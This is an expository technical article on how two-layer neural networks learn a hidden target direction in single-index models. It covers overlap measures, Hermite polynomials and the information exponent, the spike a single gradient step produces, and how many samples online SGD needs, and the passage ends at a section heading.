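# Alignment of learned weights with a hidden target direction, and what it shows about generalisation

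## What does it mean for learned weights to point in the hidden target direction?

A neural network generalises when its predictions are accurate on inputs outside its training data. Part of the usual explanation is feature learning, in which the quantities that the inner layers compute from an input change during training to suit the task. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, contrast feature learning with kernel models, which learn only how heavily to weight each feature in a fixed list.

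The explanation is hard to test on real networks because nobody knows beforehand which features are the right ones. Theorists therefore build artificial problems to which they know the answer. In the simplest of these, the label depends only on the input's component along a single hidden direction, so theorists can check whether a network has learned the right feature by measuring the angle between its weight vector and that direction. When the angle is small, they say that the weights align with the target, a use of "align" that is unrelated to human values.

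### The model and the network

An input x is a list of d numbers, each an independent draw from the standard Gaussian distribution. The hidden direction β* is a fixed vector of length 1 in the same d-dimensional space. The label is

y = g(x·β*) + noise,

where x·β* is the inner product, a single number, and the link function g turns that number into the label. This is a single-index model. With several hidden directions it becomes a multi-index model.

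In a simple example, the label is y = ReLU(x·β*), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise, and the target direction β* has weight 1/√2 on each of the first two coordinates and 0 on the rest. An input that begins (1.2, 0.4, …) has projection 1.13 onto β*, so its label is 1.13. An input that begins (−1.0, 0.2, …) has projection −0.57, so its label is 0. If the input has d = 10,000 coordinates, the other 9,998 don't affect the label, but the learner starts without that information.

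Statisticians studied such models long before deep learning theorists did. Bietti, Bruna and colleagues point out in *Learning Single-Index Models with Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) that the task splits into estimating β*, which is high-dimensional, and estimating g, which is one-dimensional. Anyone who knew β* could plot the labels against x·β* and fit a curve to data that would otherwise look like noise in 10,000 dimensions.

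The learner is a two-layer network with N neurons:

f(x) = (1/√N) · [a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)].

Each neuron i has a weight vector w_i, which is in the same space as β*, and a fixed nonlinear activation function σ. The numbers a_i are the second-layer weights. Gradient descent computes how the average squared error on the training sample would change with each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. The step size, or learning rate, controls how far the weights move.

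Most theoretical work studies networks whose layers are trained one after the other. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the second layer is held at its random initial values while the first is trained for one or more gradient steps. The first layer is then frozen, and the second is fitted by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients). In practice, both layers are trained together, but separating them makes it possible to say what the first layer has learned, because everything the network can represent about direction is in its weight vectors w_i.

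### Overlap, weak recovery and strong recovery

The overlap m of a unit vector w with the hidden direction β* is the inner product w·β*, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

A random w is nearly perpendicular to β*. If we rotate the coordinates so that β* lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of w. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The overlap is therefore about 1/√d in size, and is as likely to be negative as positive. For d = 10,000 that is 0.01, or an angle of roughly 89.4 degrees.

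*Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) uses two thresholds for success. Weak recovery means that, with probability tending to 1, the overlap stays above some fixed positive constant as the dimension d grows. Strong recovery means that the overlap tends to 1. The chance that a random vector achieves weak recovery is exponentially small in d.

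Both definitions describe what happens as d grows, so a single experiment cannot show that either is met. An overlap of 0.3 at d = 500 counts as weak recovery only if a similar overlap remains at d = 5,000 and d = 50,000. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) uses a somewhat looser definition of weak recovery, which allows the overlap to shrink no faster than a power of 1/log d. In practice, this is almost as good as a constant overlap.

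Some link functions make it impossible to recover the sign of β* from the labels. For example, if y = (x·β*)², then β* and −β* produce identical labels. For such cases, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, take the absolute value of the overlap and count alignment with either vector as a success.

### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

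How hard β* is to find depends on the link function, and the natural tool for comparing link functions under Gaussian inputs is the Hermite expansion. The Hermite polynomials begin z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z. Scaled to unit norm they are

h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6,

with h₀ = 1 for the constant. When z is a standard Gaussian variable, the average of h_j(z)h_k(z) is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Any reasonable link function is a sum of these pieces, and the coefficient of h_j is the average of g(z)h_j(z). The squared coefficients, leaving out the constant, add up to the variance of the noiseless label.

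The information exponent is the degree of the first non-constant term in the expansion whose coefficient is not zero. It can differ from the degree of the polynomial. For example, z³ has degree 3, but its correlation with z is 0.77, so its expansion contains a large h₁ term and its information exponent is 1. Subtracting 3z cancels that term exactly and leaves only the third-degree term, so z³ − 3z has an information exponent of 3.

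| Link function g(z) | Hermite expansion | Information exponent | Share of label variance outside the linear piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | 0.40 + 0.5h₁ + 0.28h₂ + … | 1 | 27% |
| z³ | 3h₁ + √6h₃ | 1 | 40% |
| z² | 1 + √2h₂ | 2 | 100% |
| z³ − 3z | √6h₃ | 3 | 100% |

The exponent matters because of an identity that Bietti and colleagues use throughout their analysis. If w and β* are unit vectors with overlap m, the average of h_j(x·w)h_k(x·β*) over Gaussian inputs is m^j when j = k, and 0 otherwise. The degree-j piece of a neuron's output therefore correlates only with the degree-j piece of the label, and this correlation is proportional to m^j.

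At a random start in 10,000 dimensions, with m = 0.01, the factor is 0.01 for a linear piece, 0.0001 for a quadratic piece and 0.000001 for a cubic one. A neuron that starts nearly perpendicular to β* therefore gets almost no signal about the direction of β* if the label is z³ − 3z, and a comparatively strong one if the label is z³. Ben Arous and colleagues introduced the exponent for this reason. They defined it as the order of the first non-zero term in the expansion of the expected loss around m = 0. For Gaussian inputs and a network whose activation equals the link function, their definition gives the same degree as the Hermite one.

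### The baseline: random features

Showing that feature learning helps requires a baseline without it. The usual baseline is the random features model, which is the same network with the first layer fixed at its random initialisation and only the second layer trained. In the proportional regime, where the sample size n, the dimension d and the width N all grow at fixed ratios to one another, this model does no better than a linear fit, even though its neurons are nonlinear and enough of them can approximate complicated functions.

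Proposition 1 of *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower bound on the test error of the random features model, measured against the noiseless label. If the target is written as a constant plus a linear function of x plus a remainder, the error is at least the average squared size of the remainder, whatever the ridge penalty. The same bound holds for the neural tangent kernel, which describes a network whose weights barely move from their random starting values, and for kernels that depend only on distances or inner products between inputs.

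A rough count shows where the floor comes from. Each random neuron has an overlap of about 1/√d with β*. By the Hermite identity, the squared correlation between its linear piece and that of the label is about 1/d, while for the quadratic pieces it is about 1/d². There are about d neurons, and they point in nearly unrelated directions, so their contributions roughly add. The linear total is therefore of order 1, while the quadratic total is of order 1/d and vanishes as d grows. The totals for higher degrees vanish faster. The nonlinear part of every random neuron is therefore noise for predicting the label. In the exact version of this statement, called Gaussian equivalence, the nonlinear feature map has the same test error as a noisy linear one.

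In the ReLU example, the noiseless label has variance 0.34. The linear piece accounts for 0.25, so the test error with random features cannot fall below the remaining 0.09. If a target has no linear piece, the best linear predictor is a constant and explains none of the label's variance.

This failure comes from the fixed features, not from a shortage of data. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) note in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* that a number of samples proportional to d is enough to learn a single-index target for generic link functions, provided that the method adapts to the data. So if a network in the proportional regime gets its error on a nonlinear target below the linear floor, its first layer must have learned something about β*. Failing to get below the floor doesn't show that the first layer learned nothing about β*, because the layer can change, and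 even improve the predictions, without getting the error that low.

The floor also holds only in its regime. Ba and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, for inputs on a sphere, kernel methods need on the order of d² samples to learn more than linear functions, which means a hundred million at d = 10,000. More neurons alone would not help. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz, 2024) derives the test error when n and N grow as arbitrary powers of d, and shows that the scarcer of the two sets the limit. Gaussian equivalence also becomes less reliable beyond linear scaling. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that when n and N both grow as d², the equivalence predicts the wrong error for single-index labels if either the training loss or the test loss is not squared error.

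### Three quantities that papers call alignment

The overlap defined so far applies to a single weight vector. A network has thousands, and papers use the same name for different ways of summarising their overlaps.

The most direct measure is a single neuron's overlap with the target direction, w_i·β* divided by the length of w_i. Ben Arous and colleagues track this number in a model with only one neuron. For a wide network, one can square each neuron's overlap, so that positive and negative values do not cancel, and then take the average. Takakura and Suzuki (2024) call this average the parameter alignment in *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective*.

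Ba and colleagues instead collect all the weight vectors w_i into one matrix and examine its top singular vector in input space. This is the unit vector u that maximises the sum of (u·w_i)² over all neurons. They measure alignment as the overlap of u with β*.

The top singular vector of the weight matrix can have a large overlap with β* while each neuron has almost none. Ba and colleagues analyse a single gradient step whose step size stays constant as the network grows. Such a step moves each neuron by only about 1/√N, so a typical neuron's overlap with β* stays of order 1/√d, as it was at the start. But the N small moves lie along nearly the same line, and together they add a fixed amount to the sum of squares in that direction. Once the step size passes a threshold, the top singular value separates from the others as a spike, and its vector has an overlap with β* that does not shrink as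 d grows.

The third quantity compares the hidden layer with the labels and leaves β* out. Feed in a set of test inputs and record, for each pair, the inner product of their hidden-layer outputs. The resulting table K is the hidden-layer kernel, and it shows which inputs look alike to the second layer. With the labels stacked in a vector y, *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) defines the kernel-target alignment as

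yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²),

which is large when inputs with similar labels have similar representations. The norm ‖K‖ is a matter of choice, and the choice affects the picture. In that paper's experiments the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) worked best, while two other common norms sometimes made the alignment dip just before the loss fell. Ba and colleagues use a related measure, the overlap between the label vector and the top eigenvector of K.

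Kernel alignment requires only labels, so it can be computed on real data, where no β* is available. It also measures something different from the overlap between the weights and β*. Suppose that every neuron points exactly along β*, the activation is an odd function such as tanh, the neurons have no bias terms, and the label is z² − 1, where z = x·β*. Every overlap is then 1, but tanh(z) has zero correlation with z² − 1, so the kernel alignment is essentially zero on a large sample.

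In favourable cases, parameter alignment and kernel alignment rise together. Takakura and Suzuki proved this for a very wide network of tanh neurons with biases, trained by a noisy form of gradient descent on somewhat more than d log d samples from a single-index model. The parameter alignment rises from order 1/d to a constant, and the kernel alignment from at most order 1/√d to a constant. In 10,000 dimensions those starting values are about 0.0001 and 0.01, and they differ because of how the two measures are defined, not because of anything the network has learned.

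### The claim

These definitions support a simple account in which trained networks generalise better than fixed features because gradient descent finds the hidden direction. *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) gives an early version of this account. It proves that the first-layer weights converge towards the space spanned by the hidden directions, then uses that convergence to derive a bound on the generalisation error that does not depend on the width of the network. Ba and colleagues prove that one gradient step already produces overlap, remark that one may therefore expect better predictions, and check this intuition by computing the test error.

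Tsiolis and colleagues report a stronger form of this claim from the literature on stochastic gradient descent, where weak recovery is the bottleneck. Once a neuron achieves it, reaching strong recovery and fitting the second layer take only about d further samples, up to logarithmic factors. If that holds generally, the overlap marks the point after which learning to predict well requires relatively few further samples. Kovačević and colleagues add that one can readily convert the overlap into a test error.

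The account combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is about optimisation: gradient descent finds β*. One can check this by measuring the angle between the learned weights and β*. The second is that finding β* causes the network to generalise. A rise in overlap alongside a fall in test error would not establish this, because the second layer, the activation and the amount of data also affect test error.

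## How does the first gradient step turn the weights towards the target?

The claim that gradient descent finds β* is easiest to check at the first step. The weights are still random and independent of the data, so one can write out the update by hand. Ba and colleagues did this in May 2022 for a network in the proportional regime.

At the start, the coordinates of each first-layer weight vector w_i are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so w_i has length close to 1. Each second-layer weight a_i is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/N, so it is about 1/√N in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The activation σ, like tanh, averages to zero over standard Gaussian inputs and correlates with its input. The gradient step changes only the first layer.

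### Every neuron moves along nearly the same line

The loss is half the average squared error. Ba and colleagues multiply the learning rate η by √N to cancel the factor 1/√N in front of the network. One gradient step then replaces w_i by

w_i + η a_i · (1/n) Σ_k (y_k − f(x_k)) σ′(w_i·x_k) x_k.

The sum runs over the n training examples. The step adds a small multiple of each training input to the weight vector, proportional to the network's error on that input and to the slope σ′ of the activation there. The factor a_i sets the sign and scale of the whole step.

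Two approximations simplify this expression. First, the network's initial output is negligible. It is a sum of N terms, each about 1/√N in size and random in sign, so the sum is of order 1, and the factor 1/√N shrinks it to about 0.01 when N = 10,000. The error y_k − f(x_k) is therefore almost equal to the label y_k. This approximation depends on how the network is scaled. In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) also treat the scaling usual in kernel theory, where the initial output is of order 1. With that scaling, the error replaces the label in everything that follows.

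The second approximation replaces the slope σ′(w_i·x_k) with its average. Since w_i has length close to 1, w_i·x_k is close to a standard Gaussian variable z, so the average slope is close to μ₁, the average of σ′(z). By Stein's identity, μ₁ equals the average of zσ(z), which is the coefficient of h₁ in the activation's Hermite expansion. For tanh, μ₁ is about 0.606.

With both approximations the new weight vector is

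w_i + η μ₁ a_i · (Xᵀy/n),

where the rows of X are the training inputs and Xᵀy/n = (1/n) Σ_k y_k x_k is the average input, weighted by label. The index i now appears only in w_i and in the number a_i. All N neurons move along the same line, some forwards and some backwards. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector has rank one, so the gradient is close to a rank-one matrix.

With a tanh activation, a ReLU target and n/d = 4, the part of a single neuron's move that the second approximation drops is about 30% as long as the part it keeps. The kept parts build up along one line across the network, but the dropped parts do not, because they point in a different direction for each neuron. Ba and colleagues therefore measure the error in operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a unit vector. Their Proposition 2 bounds the error, relative to the norm of the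 gradient, by a constant times (log n)²/√n.

That bound shrinks towards zero slowly. At n = 40,000 it is still 0.56 times an unspecified constant, which guarantees very little. A simulation by Ba and colleagues at d = 2,048 gives better evidence for networks of ordinary size. The measured overlaps are close to those the rank-one approximation predicts.

### How well the label-weighted average points at β*

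The direction that the network learns in its first step is thus the direction of Xᵀy/n. To see why this vector has anything to do with β*, split an input into its part along β* and the rest:

x = (x·β*)β* + x_⊥.

For Gaussian inputs, x_⊥ is independent of x·β*, and so of the label. Multiplying it by the label and averaging gives zero. What remains is the average of y(x·β*), times β*. Writing μ₁* for the average of z·g(z), which is the h₁ coefficient of the link function, we get

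average of y x = μ₁* β*.

Inputs with large labels tend to lie on the β* side of the origin, so an average that gives them more weight is shifted towards β*. For ReLU, μ₁* is 0.5.

With a finite sample the average is noisy. Along any coordinate perpendicular to β*, the product of label and input has mean 0 and variance E[y²], the average squared label. Averaging n of them leaves a variance of E[y²]/n. There are about d such coordinates, so the squared length of the noise is E[y²]d/n. It does not vanish in the proportional regime, because d/n stays fixed. The squared length of Xᵀy/n therefore tends to

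L² = μ₁*² + E[y²]d/n,

and the cosine of its angle with β* tends to μ₁*/L.

For the noiseless ReLU target, E[y²] is 0.5. With four samples per dimension, L² = 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, and the cosine is 0.5/0.612, or about 0.82. The cosine falls to 0.58 with one sample per dimension, and reaching 0.99 requires nearly a hundred. One step at a fixed ratio n/d can therefore achieve weak but not strong recovery.

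Subtracting the average label before the step removes part of this noise. The average ReLU label is 0.40, which raises E[y²] without raising μ₁*. Subtracting it from the labels lowers E[y²] to their variance, 0.34, and raises the cosine at n/d = 4 from 0.82 to 0.86.

### The step-size threshold

After the step, the weight matrix is the random starting matrix plus a rank-one matrix. The vector a of second-layer weights has length close to 1, so the strength of the rank-one part is

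θ = η μ₁ L.

The singular values of the starting matrix fill an interval whose upper edge is 1 + √(N/d). Whether the top singular vector of the sum picks up the new direction depends on how θ compares with this random background. Theorem 3 of Ba and colleagues gives the answer in the proportional limit. If θ is at most (N/d)^(1/4), the top singular value stays at the edge and its vector has an overlap with β* that tends to 0. If θ is larger, the top singular value leaves the bulk as a spike, and the squared overlap of its vector with β* tends to

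(μ₁*²/L²) · [1 − (N/d + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + 1))].

The first factor is the squared cosine between Xᵀy/n and β*, and accounts for the noise in the data. The second factor is the squared cosine between the top singular vector and Xᵀy/n, and accounts for the randomness of the initial weights. The second factor is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 as the step size grows. The theorem as printed leaves label noise out of L, but the proof includes it, and E[y²] in the formula for L includes both the signal and the noise.

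Changes of this kind are called BBP transitions, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who found one in a related random-matrix problem. Classical results give the overlap with the vector added to the random matrix. Here that vector is Xᵀy/n, which contains β* as a component, so Ba and colleagues had to extend the calculation to find the overlap with β*.

The location of the threshold is easier to understand from the squared top singular value, which above the threshold is

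θ² + N/d + 1 + (N/d)/θ².

The first two terms are the squared stretch along Xᵀy/n, with N/d coming from the random weights and θ² from the step. The other two arise because the top singular vector can tilt away from Xᵀy/n towards random directions that the initial weights happen to stretch strongly, which combines the two sources of stretch. The expression is smallest when θ² = √(N/d), where it equals (1 + √(N/d))², the squared edge of the bulk. When θ² is below √(N/d), the most stretched direction comes from the bulk alone.

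For a tanh network with as many neurons as input dimensions (N/d = 1), a ReLU target, four samples per dimension and no label noise, the bulk ends at 2 and μ₁L = 0.606 × 0.612 = 0.371. The threshold θ = 1 therefore corresponds to a step size of 1/0.371, or about 2.70.

| Step size η | Strength θ | Top singular value | Overlap of its vector with β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.01 | 0.36 |
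| 4 | 1.48 | 2.16 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 2.23 | 2.68 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 3.71 | 3.98 | 0.79 |

For example, at η = 4, θ² is 2.20. With N/d = 1, the second factor reduces to 1 − 1/θ², which is 0.55, and the first is 0.25/0.375 = 0.67. Their product is 0.36, so the overlap is √0.36 = 0.60. The overlap cannot exceed the cosine of Xᵀy/n, about 0.82, however large the step. A wider network needs a larger step. With sixteen neurons per input dimension, the threshold for η doubles to about 5.4.

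These are limits for infinitely large networks. In a finite network, the overlap rises gradually around the threshold instead of starting from exactly zero. At η = 3, the spike would be hard to see in a histogram of singular values because it lies only 0.01 beyond the edge of the bulk.

### What the spike does and does not reveal

The zero in the first row of the table is a fact about the top singular vector, and the weights at η = 2 do contain information about β*. Consider the sum of all the weight vectors, each multiplied by its own a_i. The random parts add up to a vector of length about 1, and the rank-one parts add up to η μ₁ · Xᵀy/n. The overlap of this sum with β* is

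0.606/√(1 + 0.55) = 0.49,

although the top singular vector has none. Nothing special happens to this sum at η = 2.70. The choice of summary matters in practice too, because the second layer has access to combinations of neurons that the top singular vector misses. This fits another result of Ba and colleagues, that for odd activations any positive step size of order 1 lowers the test error somewhat, whether or not a spike has appeared.

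A spike does not prove alignment, because its strength θ depends on the length of Xᵀy/n, and noise makes that vector longer. If μ₁* is zero, the vector is all noise, yet a large enough step still produces a spike. Moniri and Hassani ran such a case with the link function z³ − 3z, whose h₁ coefficient is zero, in a network with 14,000 input dimensions, 20,000 neurons and 40,000 samples. After the first step, one singular value stood clear of the bulk, but by their theory the overlap of its singular vector with β* tends to zero.

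For the same reason, more data does not always increase the overlap. Ba and colleagues remark that the overlap is greatest in the limit of unlimited data, but in the worked example their formula gives this result only for step sizes above about 4.7. At η = 4, unlimited data would give an overlap of about 0.56, compared with 0.60 for four samples per dimension. With more data, Xᵀy/n contains less noise and points more accurately at β*, but it is also shorter, so the spike stands out less from the initial weights.

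### Single neurons: small and large steps

In the worked example at η = 4, the top singular vector makes an angle of about 53 degrees with β*. A typical neuron is still almost perpendicular to it. The step changes the inner product w_i·β* by

η μ₁ μ₁* a_i = 1.21 a_i,

and a_i is only about 1/√N. With d = N = 10,000, the inner product has a typical size of 0.010 before the step. The step adds an independent amount of typical size 0.012, which brings the total to about 0.016. The neuron's length hardly changes, so its overlap is also about 0.016.

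These small moves add up in the sum of squares that defines the top singular vector. The sum rises from 1 to 2.47 along β* but stays near 1 along a typical direction unrelated to the labels.

Ba and colleagues prove that each neuron still moves by at most about 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, after any fixed number of steps with η of order 1. They describe such a network as still close to the kernel regime.

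Individual neurons move noticeably only if the step size η grows with the width N. With η = √N, the factor 1/√N in a_i cancels, and w_i·β* changes by 0.303 √N a_i, where √N a_i is a standard Gaussian. In the worked example, a neuron with a_i = 1/√N goes from an overlap near zero to about 0.28. One with a_i three times as large reaches 0.59, and one with a_i close to zero hardly moves. About half of the neurons end up leaning towards −β*. This spread is useful because neurons that have moved by different amounts respond differently to the same projection x·β*.

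When the learning rate η is of order √N, the first gradient step changes a neuron's output on a typical input by about as much as the size of the output itself. If η grew faster than √N, the inputs to the activation function would grow without bound as the network widened, so √N is the largest sensible order. The "maximal update parameterization", a set of rules for choosing initial weights and learning rates so that very wide networks still learn features, uses the same scaling.

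Moniri and Hassani note that, at η of order √N, the part of the gradient that the rank-one approximation dropped is as large in operator norm as the initial weight matrix and behaves essentially like extra independent noise in the untrained weights. In *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024) build on this picture of random features plus a spike to calculate the test error exactly.

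With step sizes between the two scalings, such as N^0.3, the spike grows without limit as the network widens, while each neuron's own overlap still shrinks to zero. The regimes are defined by how the learning rate changes with width, so a single value, such as a rate of 10 in a network of 10,000 neurons, doesn't determine the regime.

### Targets without a linear part

Every overlap so far is proportional to μ₁*. If the link function is z² − 1, its information exponent is 2 and μ₁* is zero. The average of y x is then the zero vector, and Xᵀy/n is pure sampling noise. Its overlap with β* is of order 1/√d, no better than a random vector's, and changing η does not improve it. The first step is also limited when the target has several hidden directions. Moniri and Hassani explain that it learns only one weighted sum of them, with each direction weighted in proportion to its h₁ coefficient, so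 directions with a zero coefficient are left out.

The gradient does contain information about such targets, in the part that the rank-one approximation drops. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, published weeks after Ba and colleagues, made this part the centre of their analysis. They took a ReLU network and expanded the average of y σ′(w·x) x, which determines the first gradient, in powers of 1/√d. Once the constant and linear parts of the target are gone, the first term is

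Hw/√(2π).

Here H is the target's Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives, averaged over inputs. For a single-index target, H equals the average of g″(z) times β*β*ᵀ. If g(z) = z² − 1, then g″(z) is always 2, so Hw = 2mβ*, where m is the neuron's initial overlap with β*. The term is then about 0.80mβ*.

So the gradient again points along β*, but its strength is proportional to m, the overlap that the neuron already has by chance. For a linear part, the strength does not depend on m. A neuron that starts at m = 0.01 gets a signal of 0.008, whereas the tanh neuron in the worked example gets a signal of 0.303 from the ReLU target, which has a linear part. The direction of the update depends on the signs of both m and the second-layer weight. A positive weight moves the neuron further towards whichever of β* and −β* it is already closer to, and a negative weight moves it away from that direction.

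Comparing this signal with the sampling noise gives the number of samples needed. The signal is about 1/√d in size. The noise in one neuron's gradient is about √(d/n), as before, because the gradient averages n random vectors in d dimensions. The signal exceeds the noise only if n is greater than about d², whereas a constant multiple of d is enough when there is a linear part.

The average Hessian is zero for z³ − 3z, because the second derivative, 6z, averages to zero. The next term of the expansion is proportional to m², or 1/d, and takes about d³ samples to isolate. Moniri and Hassani cite a proof by Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues that a single step needs on the order of d^k samples when the information exponent is k. The activation must also have a Hermite piece of the right degree. ReLU has one of degree 2, but tanh does not, so a tanh network without bias terms would get no signal from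 the average Hessian however many samples it had.

Damian and colleagues adapt the training procedure to bring this weak term out:

- They fit a constant and a linear function to the labels and subtract both before training. Otherwise the linear part would dominate the gradient, and every neuron would move along one line.
- They start the neurons in pairs that cancel each other, so that the network's output is exactly zero at first.
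- They use a step size of about √d, which brings a gradient of size 1/√d up to order 1.
- They apply weight decay, which shrinks the current weights at each step, at exactly the rate that cancels the random initial weights in the first step.

After that step, a neuron's weight vector is a multiple of its own gradient. No random matrix remains to obscure the signal, so there is no threshold like the one in Theorem 3. With many more than d² samples, typical neurons for the target z² − 1 point almost exactly along β* or −β*. If the target has r hidden directions and H has rank r, the vectors Hw span the same space as those directions. For polynomials of degree p whose H has rank r, Damian and colleagues prove that about d²r + dr^p samples are enough for the full procedure, including training the second layer, whereas kernel methods need about d^p.

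One experiment tested the d² requirement by training a network in two phases. In the first, the whole network was trained on a target with a quadratic and a cubic piece along one direction. In the second, the first layer was kept fixed and only the output layer was retrained, on a purely cubic target along the same direction. With d or fewer samples in the first phase, the second phase needed about d³ samples, as many as a kernel method with no information about the direction. With d² or more, a handful of new samples reduced the error, which shows that the first phase had learned the direction. The input dimension was only 10, so d² means 100 samples, and the experiment is too small to determine the exponent precisely.

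Damian and colleagues show a sense in which the condition on H is necessary. For every degree p, they construct polynomials that depend on one hidden direction and that no "correlational statistical query" algorithm can learn easily. Such an algorithm receives only averages of the label times some function of the input, each with a limited error. Gradient descent on the squared loss fits this description. Setting the permitted error to 1/√n, the usual size of sampling error with n samples, suggests that gradient methods need at least d^(p/2) samples. Damian and colleagues call this step heuristic because the theorem allows an adversary to choose the errors, whereas sampling errors are random.

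For quadratic targets, the lower bound rules out only sample sizes below about d, while the first-step analysis needs d² samples. Damian and colleagues suspect that their d² figure is too high, because Chen and colleagues had already shown that about d samples are enough to learn quadratic polynomials with few hidden directions.

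## How does the overlap grow over many steps on fresh data?

When a target's information exponent k is above 1, the first gradient step moves a neuron only slightly towards β*. Each step increases the overlap m, and a larger m makes the next step move the neuron further towards β*. For the target z² − 1, many small steps recover β* with about d log d samples in total, instead of the d² required for one large step.

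The simplest procedure to analyse is online gradient descent, also called one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step draws one new example, moves the weights slightly to reduce the error on it, and discards it. The number of steps therefore equals the number of samples, and each new example is independent of the current weights.

### The recursion for the overlap

Ben Arous and colleagues study a single neuron whose activation equals the link function g. They rescale its weight vector w to length 1 after every step, so its expected error depends only on the overlap m. By the Hermite identity, the expected squared error is

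2 Σ_j c_j² (1 − m^j) + noise variance,

where c_j is the coefficient of h_j in g. The error falls as m rises, at a rate of 2 Σ_j j c_j² m^(j−1). Because w has to stay on the unit sphere, the change in m also carries a factor of 1 − m²: a vector that already points near β* has little room left to turn. With a learning rate of δ/d, the average change in m at each step is

(δ/d) · (1 − m²) · 2 Σ_j j c_j² m^(j−1).

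While m is small, the lowest power of m outweighs the others, and it comes from the first non-constant Hermite term. The recursion becomes

m_new ≈ m + (δ/d) · C · m^(k−1), with C = 2k c_k².

For ReLU, k = 1 and C = 0.5, so the push is 0.5 wherever the neuron starts. For z³ − 3z, k = 3 and C = 36, so the push is 36m², which is 0.0036 at m = 0.01.

We can compare exponents by setting C to 1, dropping the factor 1 − m², and measuring time in units of d/δ steps. The overlap m then grows at rate m^(k−1). Integrating this gives the time m takes to rise from 0.01, a typical random start in 10,000 dimensions, to 0.5.

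| Information exponent k | Growth rate of m | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Share of that time spent below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 18% |
| 2 | m | 3.9 | 59% |
| 3 | m² | 98 | 92% |
| 4 | m³ | 5,000 | 99% |

For k = 2, the overlap grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 units. For k = 4, doubling from 0.01 to 0.02 takes 3,750 units, while doubling from 0.25 to 0.5 takes 6.

The sign of the starting overlap matters when k is odd and at least 3. The push is then positive on both sides of zero, so a neuron that starts with a negative overlap moves up towards zero, where the push fades. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore assume that m ≥ 0 at the start, which is true of a random vector half the time. For even k, a neuron with a negative overlap moves towards −β*, which is just as good if the link function is even.

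### Why noise forces smaller steps

The recursion describes the average step, but a real step follows the gradient on a single example. That gradient is mostly noise, which limits δ in two ways.

Most of the noise is perpendicular to β*. The gradient on one example is a multiple of the input, so its length is about √d, and a step moves w sideways by about δ/√d. By Pythagoras, the length of w grows by a factor of about 1 + δ²/(2d), and rescaling w to length 1 shrinks the overlap by the same factor. Each step therefore loses about δ²m/(2d) and gains Cδm^(k−1)/d. The gain is larger only if

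δ < 2C m^(k−2).

For k = 1 or 2, a constant δ satisfies this condition from the start. For k ≥ 3, the starting overlap of 1/√d means δ can be at most about d^(−(k−2)/2). In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, that limit is 0.01 for k = 3 and 0.0001 for k = 4.

The rest of the noise lies along β*. It pushes m up or down at random by about δ/d per step, which adds up to about δ√T/d after T steps. This total must stay below about 1/√d so that it doesn't outweigh the starting overlap.

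For k ≥ 3, the climb takes about d^(k/2−1) units of time, and each unit is d/δ steps. With the largest workable δ, the total is

d^(k/2−1) · d · d^(k/2−1) = d^(k−1) steps,

and the accumulated noise along β* is then about 1/√d, right at its limit. At d = 10,000, a target with k = 3 needs on the order of a hundred million samples, and one with k = 4 a trillion.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match this count up to logarithms:

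- For k = 1, strong recovery requires the number of samples per dimension to grow without limit, however slowly. A large enough constant number gives weak recovery.
- For k = 2, d(log d)² samples are enough if one lets their number grow slightly faster than that, and fewer than order d log d are too few.
- For k ≥ 3, the thresholds are d^(k−1)(log d)² and d^(k−1), read in the same way.

Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) show with a short calculation in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* that enlarging the steps as the overlap grows would not make the climb much faster for k ≥ 3. With the best step size at every moment, the overlap m gains about m^(2k−3)/d per step, so climbing from 1/√d still takes about d^(k−1) steps. Nearly all of these steps come at the start, when the step size has to be small anyway.

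The same counts hold when the activation differs from the link function, as long as their degree-k coefficients have the same sign. Tsiolis and colleagues prove this for polynomial activations, showing that d^(k−1) samples are necessary and sufficient for k ≥ 2, up to logarithmic factors. For k = 1, *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* proves that ReLU networks of any width, trained online with weight decay, learn any smooth increasing link function of at most polynomial growth from a number of samples almost linear in d. The recursion suggests why the number is almost linear. An increasing function has a positive average slope, so by Stein's identity its h₁ coefficient is positive and k = 1.

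### The search phase and the descent phase

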